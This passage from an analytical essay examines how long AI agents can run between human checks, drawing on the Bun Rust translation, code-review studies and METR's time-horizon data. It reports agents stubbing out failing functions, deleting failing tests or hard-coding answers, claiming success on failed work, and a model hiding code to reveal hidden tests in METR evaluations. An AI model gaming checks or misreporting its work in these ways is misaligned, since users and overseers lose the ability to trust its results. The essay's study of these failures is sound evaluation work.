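Someone who isn't approving every action has time to start a second agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research division were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of agent time per working day, or roughly one agent running day and night, so it doesn't mean that each researcher had three agents running at once.

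Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. A growing number ran four or more agents at once, including agents started by other agents. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, but most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly".

### How many agents can one person supervise?

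Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for this. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and their colleagues used it to estimate *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can keep working. It depends on how long a robot can be left alone and how long the person needs each time she returns to it. For agents,

agents per person = 1 + *N*/*I*,

where *N* is the length of an uninterrupted run and *I* is the time each check takes. While one agent works for *N* minutes, she can make *N*/*I* checks on other agents, and the 1 is the agent she has just left.

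If each check takes five minutes, one person can supervise two agents that run for five minutes at a time, or ten that run for 45 minutes. This gain depends on checking 45 minutes of work as quickly as five minutes of work, which is possible only if the person checks something other than the work itself, such as a test result.

If each check instead takes four minutes plus 12 seconds for every minute the agent has worked, a check after five minutes still takes five minutes, but a check after 45 minutes takes 13. The last column of the table assumes slower review, with each check taking 2.5 minutes plus 30 seconds for every minute of work.

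| Length of run | Every check takes 5 minutes | Review takes 12 seconds per minute of work | Review takes 30 seconds per minute of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 agents | 2 agents | 2 agents |
| 45 minutes | 10 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 hours | 49 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Upper limit | None | 6 | 3 |

If reviewing one minute of an agent's work takes *r* minutes, a supervisor can oversee at most 1 + 1/*r* agents, however long the agents run between checks. Once runs are long enough that the fixed time per check is negligible, she can oversee more agents only if review gets faster.

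Careful review of code can easily take longer than writing it. In Jellyfish's data, long runs with little human involvement added an average of about 11,800 lines of code each. Reading all those lines at 500 an hour would take almost 24 hours. Some were probably copied or generated files that nobody needs to read, but people can't be reading most of the rest closely. If review takes ten times as long as the run, a single agent spends most of its time waiting for review.

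The formula also leaves out the time the supervisor needs to remember what each agent was doing, and it assumes that no two agents will need her at once. It counts every minute of a run as useful, although the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" was stuck for most of its 22-minute run.

Even so, long runs can save a person's time without making the agent more productive. Jellyfish Research found that the longest 0.1% of runs led to about 11 times as many merged pull requests per run as the shortest 90%. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The long runs lasted at least 12 times as long as the short ones, so they produced no more merged changes per minute, although Jellyfish describes the gain as more than proportional. They did produce more merged changes for each time a person instructed the agent.

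### Translating Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives probably the best evidence that delegating long stretches of work to AI agents is already practical. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimates that translating its 535,496 lines of Zig would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

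Before starting the agents, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had Claude write the result down as a guide. He then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, so that reasoning couldn't mislead them.

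The compiler first found about 16,000 errors in the code, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through Bun's tests, which contain more than a million individual checks. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

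The tests made this possible. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they could check the new program in the same way as the old one. Willison (2026), who writes about programming with AI, calls this "a crucial enabling factor". Most software projects don't have both a finished program that defines the right behaviour and a million checks for testing a new version against it.

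Sumner supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when he saw a problem. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began undoing one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Both times, he changed the instructions for all the agents instead of fixing the code by hand. He could supervise 64 agents alone because he reviewed the process closely but only part of the code.

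At least 19 faults got past the tests, and the team has since fixed them. One broke the live preview of some web pages because Rust left out a necessary line when it built the version for users, while the version that developers test with still worked. But the new release also fixes 128 faults from the old one, and Claude Code has used the translated Bun since June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its models before release, so his account isn't independent. Still, the program is widely used, so serious damage would be hard to hide.

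### When people cannot keep up with review

Most companies have to rely on colleagues' reviews to catch errors that their tests miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a software company that gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

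Output per developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. More people were also contributing, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. By these percentages, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

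Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may have been catching few problems. Or the damage may take longer to appear, or may appear as outages and code that is hard to maintain, which the study didn't measure. The researchers treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower harm.

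The study didn't record how long the agents ran, so it can't show whether long runs are harder to review than short ones. But longer runs would let each developer produce still more, and the reviewers were already behind. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size.

Reviewers are turning to AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention, and 14% directed agents that did the reviewing. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests was one reason. These tools reduce the work of review and let one person supervise more agents, but only if they catch the errors that matter. If an AI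 summary repeats the agent's mistake, the reviewer may finish sooner but is more likely to miss it.

### Work that takes an expert to judge

Some results have no test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

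The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own, and then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five.

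The agents regularly sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of going back to a better idea. Both had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, about 7% of the time they had. A researcher who looked at the work on the first evening might have saved most of the six days, although the experiment didn't test this. For open-ended work, an early check of the direction is probably more useful than several later ones.

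Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had already chosen their own approach to the same question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw much the same failures. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. The effort of checking may fall more slowly than the number of failures, because judging each paper took an expert who had spent months on the question, and grading in this depth takes days.

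In OpenAI's records of ordinary research work over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune reported those hours as the time the agents took, which makes the result sound like a measure of how long agents ran without interruption.

An intervention doesn't prove the agent would have failed without it, since the researcher may have added information or changed her mind. Almost half of these successes needed no help. But the figure leaves out unsuccessful tasks, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how likely a job of that length is to succeed if she leaves it alone. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work.

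### Failures that look like successes

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, rejects most claims that agents have worked successfully unattended. He argues that agents often fail at a task, report success and build later work on the result, which he calls "silent failing". He says that in the cases he looked into where he was reasonably sure nobody had intervened, the agents hadn't done the work reliably.

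Gorman often finds this with mutation testing, in which a programmer deliberately breaks the code to see whether its tests notice. If the tests still pass, they would have missed a real fault of that kind. He adds that agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting the ones that fail or by writing the expected answer directly into the code. He gives no counts, so we can't tell from his post how common these problems are.

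Gorman concludes that there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long unattended runs, and growing reasons to think this kind of technology will never achieve them. The Bun translation doesn't refute him, because Sumner was watching, but it does show that agents can do a very large job well with much less human attention per line of code than such work used to need. Gorman's prediction goes well beyond his evidence.

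His point about silent failure is much stronger. A run that nobody interrupts looks the same in the usage records whether the work was sound or the user missed errors. In Jellyfish's data, 83% of the longest runs had little human involvement, which could mean that the agents needed no help or that nobody was checking.

### When delegation saves time

Delegating a job makes sense when instructing the agent and checking its work take less time than doing the job. Suppose the job would take *T* minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability *s*, instructions take *i* minutes and checking takes *v* minutes. If the agent fails, the user notices and does the whole job herself. On average, delegation saves her

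*sT* − *i* − *v*

minutes. The table applies this to a two-hour job that takes ten minutes to explain.

| How she checks the result | Time to check | Time saved if the agent succeeds 80% of the time | Time saved if it succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reliable tests | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Reads it carefully | 45 minutes | 41 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Repeats most of the work | 90 minutes | −4 minutes | 14 minutes |

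Raising the agent's success rate from 80% to 95% removes three-quarters of the failures and saves her 18 minutes per job. Replacing a careful reading with reliable tests saves 40 minutes, even if the agent doesn't improve. Even a very good agent is of little use to her if she has to repeat most of the work to check it.

She could also save time by checking less carefully, but she would miss some failures. Suppose a five-minute skim catches only half of them, and each one she misses takes ten hours to fix later. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, skimming saves her an average of 33 minutes per job, compared with 41 for careful reading. Yet skimming will seem better for a while, because she saves 40 minutes of reading immediately and has to fix a missed failure in only one job in ten.

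Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, partly because their work is easy to check. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, compare versions and review changes before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take the same expertise as producing it. A lawyer who has to reread every case behind a memo saves less time than a programmer whose tests run in a minute, even if their agents make equally few errors. People in these fields may therefore be slower to let agents run unattended for long periods than the models' abilities would suggest.

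Long runs suit work that is easy to check, easy to undo and clearly specified. Bun's old version defined what the new one should do, its tests checked the result, and Sumner could have discarded the work at any time before merging it. The research papers were just as easy to discard, but the agents had no clear standard to aim for and only an expert could judge the result. Refunds are often easy to specify and check, but a shop may never recover money it has sent to the wrong person.

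People can also change a job to make it more suitable for long runs between checks. The programmer with the double-charging bug could first write a test that reproduces the fault on a copy of the shop's data. The agent could then spend hours searching for the cause, and she could check its fix in minutes. She would need to keep the test where the agent can't edit it and approve the fix herself before it reaches customers.

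## How fast might the safe interval grow?

METR's time horizons double every three to seven months, depending on which models and tasks go into the estimate. The safe interval will probably grow more slowly. On real research tasks at OpenAI, agents seem to have improved much less at 80% reliability than at 50%. Also, if errors halve, a user who wants to waste as little work as possible should make the interval less than twice as long.

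### METR's estimates so far

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows five of the new estimates, followed by METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from METR's website, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
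|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h |

The first five rows predate METR's March correction to its fitting procedure, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and the table covers more than seven doublings, so the correction barely changes the overall trend.

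The choice of tasks matters more. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the results are genuine.

METR is also unsure how long its tasks take people. Where it had to estimate the time instead of measuring it, about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR believes, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. METR's rough correction for this would cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%.

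### The gap between 50% and 80%

The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon to someone who leaves an agent alone. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. That model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, or at least four times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was also about four times the 80% horizon.

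The tenfold gap for Opus 4.6 is therefore unusual. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post arguing that horizons now grow tenfold a year, calls the divergence odd because the two horizons had historically moved together. It repeats a suggestion that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, and METR's own checks support this. With a single slope for all models, the version that predicted best, METR's figures imply horizons for Opus 4.6 of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%, a fivefold gap. Part of the apparent leap to 12 hours probably came from how METR fitted the curve rather than from an improvement in the model.

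### Why measurement fails above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the data contain very little evidence of where its success rate would fall to half. METR's chart has therefore carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

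Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differ only in how METR scored the runs where it caught the model cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

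METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has a very wide interval.

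METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The lowest is the most useful for delegation, since a user can't rely on work that an agent produced by breaking the rules. But it depends on whether a model cheats as well as on its skill. A model that could have solved a task honestly scores zero if it cheats, so its horizon could lengthen just because it cheats less. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

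### Results since October

METR released new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

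In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the best horizon rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours in September, doubling every four months. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different sets of tasks and the second is third-hand.

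Models did much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, links this to training, since reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

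### Three months or seven?

In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon would grow 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

Part of the recent acceleration comes from a change in METR's tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new set, compared with 109 days on the older one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress appear faster even though the models were largely the same. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

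Four months is a reasonable middle estimate of the doubling time for horizons on well-specified software tasks. It is slower than the 89-day trend, which rests on less than two years of data, and it fits the rise from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra. The seven-month trend has the longest record, but horizons in 2026 have grown faster than it predicts.

Progress could also speed up if AI helps build better AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. METR found that the company's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the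 acceleration.

### Slower progress on real research work

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on data the companies published about their own staff's use of agents. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart using benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

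Much of that gap may come from how the two sides measure human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the job, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even with an adjustment for that difference, the benchmark-based estimates would be three or four times too long.

Naam's case is stronger on growth, though, because a difference in counting can't explain why growth was slower. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the best-known forecasts implied. OpenAI's own summary looks different at first. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

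| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both accounts can be right. A logistic curve through the two March figures reaches 50% success at about 50 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes. A curve through the October figures reaches 50% at about 2 hours 15 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. On this calculation, the 50% horizon took five months to double, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third over seven months. The curve flattened because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

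The calculation extrapolates a line through two points far beyond the tasks it is based on, so the 80% figures are very uncertain. However, its 16-minute result for October matches Naam's analysis. Another possible explanation is that researchers gave agents harder or vaguer jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress on tasks of any given length.

For long unsupervised runs, the slow growth at an 80% success rate matters more than the fast growth at 50%. Success also varies widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs but only 25% of the time when they wrote software for running finished models. A user could therefore lengthen the interval between checks for monitoring jobs long before doing so for writing that software.

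### Long tasks with a deadline

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software. Runs averaged 239 steps. The agents could see a few simple checks, but most of the credit came from hidden ones, so agents could not succeed by fixing only the visible faults.

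Grok 4.5 did best, earning at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each did so on 15.2%, and the average across all models was 6.4%.

These scores measure errors less directly than they seem to. In 518 of the 660 unsuccessful runs that Li and colleagues classified, the agent was still working when its 90 minutes ran out. A user without a deadline could have let those runs continue, though they weren't close to finishing. They had earned between 10% and 35% of the credit on average, depending on the model. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks until they were hard for one current model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the low scores are partly a result of the test's design. A single round of testing also can't show how fast scores are rising.

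The 124 runs in which an agent stopped early are more worrying for someone planning to leave it alone. In 14 of them, the agent had earned at least 75% of the credit and apparently judged the job finished. Seven models stopped short on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left. A user would have come back to work that looked complete and had to find the remaining faults herself.

### What makes horizons grow?

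A trend line alone can't show when the trend will end. For that, we need some idea of why horizons grow.

Suppose that every job consists of smaller subtasks, and that an agent can't do a share *f* of all the subtasks that might come up. A job with *n* subtasks then succeeds with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

This is the compounding formula from earlier, but here the agent fails because the job includes something it doesn't know how to do, not because it slips at random. That fits GPT-5's all-or-nothing record on many of METR's tasks. As with the error rate, halving *f* roughly doubles the horizon, so if the horizon grows exponentially, *f* is shrinking exponentially.

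Growth in training data could explain why *f* shrinks so steadily. A model does well on subtasks that resemble many of its training examples, and developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially. If each tenfold increase in relevant data divides *f* by the same factor, the horizon will grow exponentially as long as the data keeps growing exponentially.

On this account, growth should slow soon. Much of the new data comes from models practising on problems that a computer can mark, and this practice uses a lot of computing power. Suppose developers increase that computing power tenfold a year while horizons double every four months. If the increase drops to fourfold a year and the relationship stays the same, horizons will double every 6.6 months. If developers have already bought most of the available chips and can expand only as fast as hardware improves, perhaps 1.5-fold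 a year, doubling will take almost two years.

The account also predicts that progress in one field will transfer poorly to others. Practice at programming provides few examples of how to negotiate with a supplier or examine a patient. METR's comparisons between fields fit this prediction. It found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. It also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR attributes the short horizons on visual tasks partly to poor perception, which more practice at programming wouldn't necessarily improve.

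The predicted slowdown is a conjecture, because nobody has yet measured how horizons depend on the amount of relevant data. Models do better when they reason for longer, even without new training. People learn new work from far fewer examples than models do, so better training methods could in principle reduce *f* without more data. Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no slowdown so far.

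### Forecasts and a projection

When METR introduced time horizons in 2025, it extended the seven-month doubling trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the best horizon was already 40 hours in September 2026, 167 hours is about two doublings away. That would take about eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 14 months if it doubles every seven. METR's projected date therefore looks too late, at least for self-contained tasks that a program can grade.

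Others forecast much faster growth. Naam recalls "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By late 2026, agents in the scenario can do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they can do tasks that take over a year. These tasks are much longer than a working week. The group has since revised its forecasts.

The group's later model depends heavily on whether each doubling comes more easily than the one before. There is a good argument that doublings must eventually get easier, because a system that could do anything a person can would be able to handle tasks of any length. But METR points out that there is very little data on how strong this effect is, and that changing this assumption moves the model's date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

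A simpler projection extends the 80% horizon at a constant doubling time. If the best agent's 80% horizon was three hours in May 2026, a little below Naam's figure for Mythos Preview, then eight hours is 1.4 doublings away and a 40-hour week is 3.7.

| The 80% horizon doubles every | It reaches 8 hours in | It reaches 40 hours in |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | September 2026 | April 2027 |
| 4 months | October 2026 | August 2027 |
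| 7 months | March 2027 | July 2028 |

Starting from four hours instead of three would bring these dates forward by five weeks to three months. Two of the dates for an eight-hour horizon have already passed, but we can't yet tell from the evidence whether agents met them. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a tenth to a quarter as long, its 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours. That range fits both the four-month and the seven-month pace.

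On real research work, the wait could be much longer. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents would have to double almost five times for them to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks. If it now doubles every five months, as the 50% horizon recently did, that will take about two years. If it keeps its own much slower pace, calculated above, that will take more than seven.

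### Why the same sum fails at 99%

METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. That would give a growth rate for the 99% horizon but not the starting point that a projection also needs.

Under the three curves compared earlier, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes (constant hazard), 12 minutes (logistic) or 2 minutes (Weibull). If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach one hour after about 3, 9 or 19 months respectively. The choice of curve therefore matters more than most disagreements about the pace of progress, and METR's data can't show which curve is right.

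The growth rate is uncertain too. If OpenAI's 80% horizon really has lagged so far behind its 50% horizon, the 99% horizon could lag even further. Agents would then take on much longer jobs every year but still fail short ones almost as often as before.

### From a longer horizon to a longer interval

A 99% horizon measures only how difficult a job the agent can do. Even an accurate one would not be a safe interval, because it leaves out the cost of checks, the errors reviewers miss and the harm nobody can undo.

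METR gives a related reason why doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can hand over. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human effort.

Suppose, optimistically, that each doubling of the horizon comes entirely from halving the rate of lasting errors. A user who accepts a fixed 5% risk per run can then double the interval between checks each time the horizon doubles. But under the square-root rule, a user who wants to waste as little work as possible should lengthen the interval by only about 41%. If the horizon doubles every four months, this second user's interval doubles every eight months. The table assumes a starting error rate of 1% per step and checks that each take as much work as ten steps.

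| | Now | In two years, if horizons double every 7 months | In two years, if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting errors per step | 1% | 0.09% | 0.016% |
| Limit for a 5% risk | 5 steps | 55 steps | 328 steps |
| Least-cost interval | 45 steps | 147 steps | 358 steps |

At the faster pace, the limit for a 5% risk grows 64-fold in two years and the least-cost interval grows 8-fold. Both would be shorter if horizons grew partly because agents finished the same job in fewer steps, since the risk per step would then have fallen by less.

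Neither calculation gives an interval for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent becomes 64 times less likely to send a wrong refund, its user may reasonably stop approving small refunds. For a deletion that could cost the shop $100,000, the same improvement would lower an error rate of one in 10,000 to one in 640,000, and the expected loss per deletion from $10 to about 16 cents. Approval might then cost more than it saves, but she would have to trust the lower error rate before skipping it. Confirming that rate from experience would take about two million deletions without a mistake.
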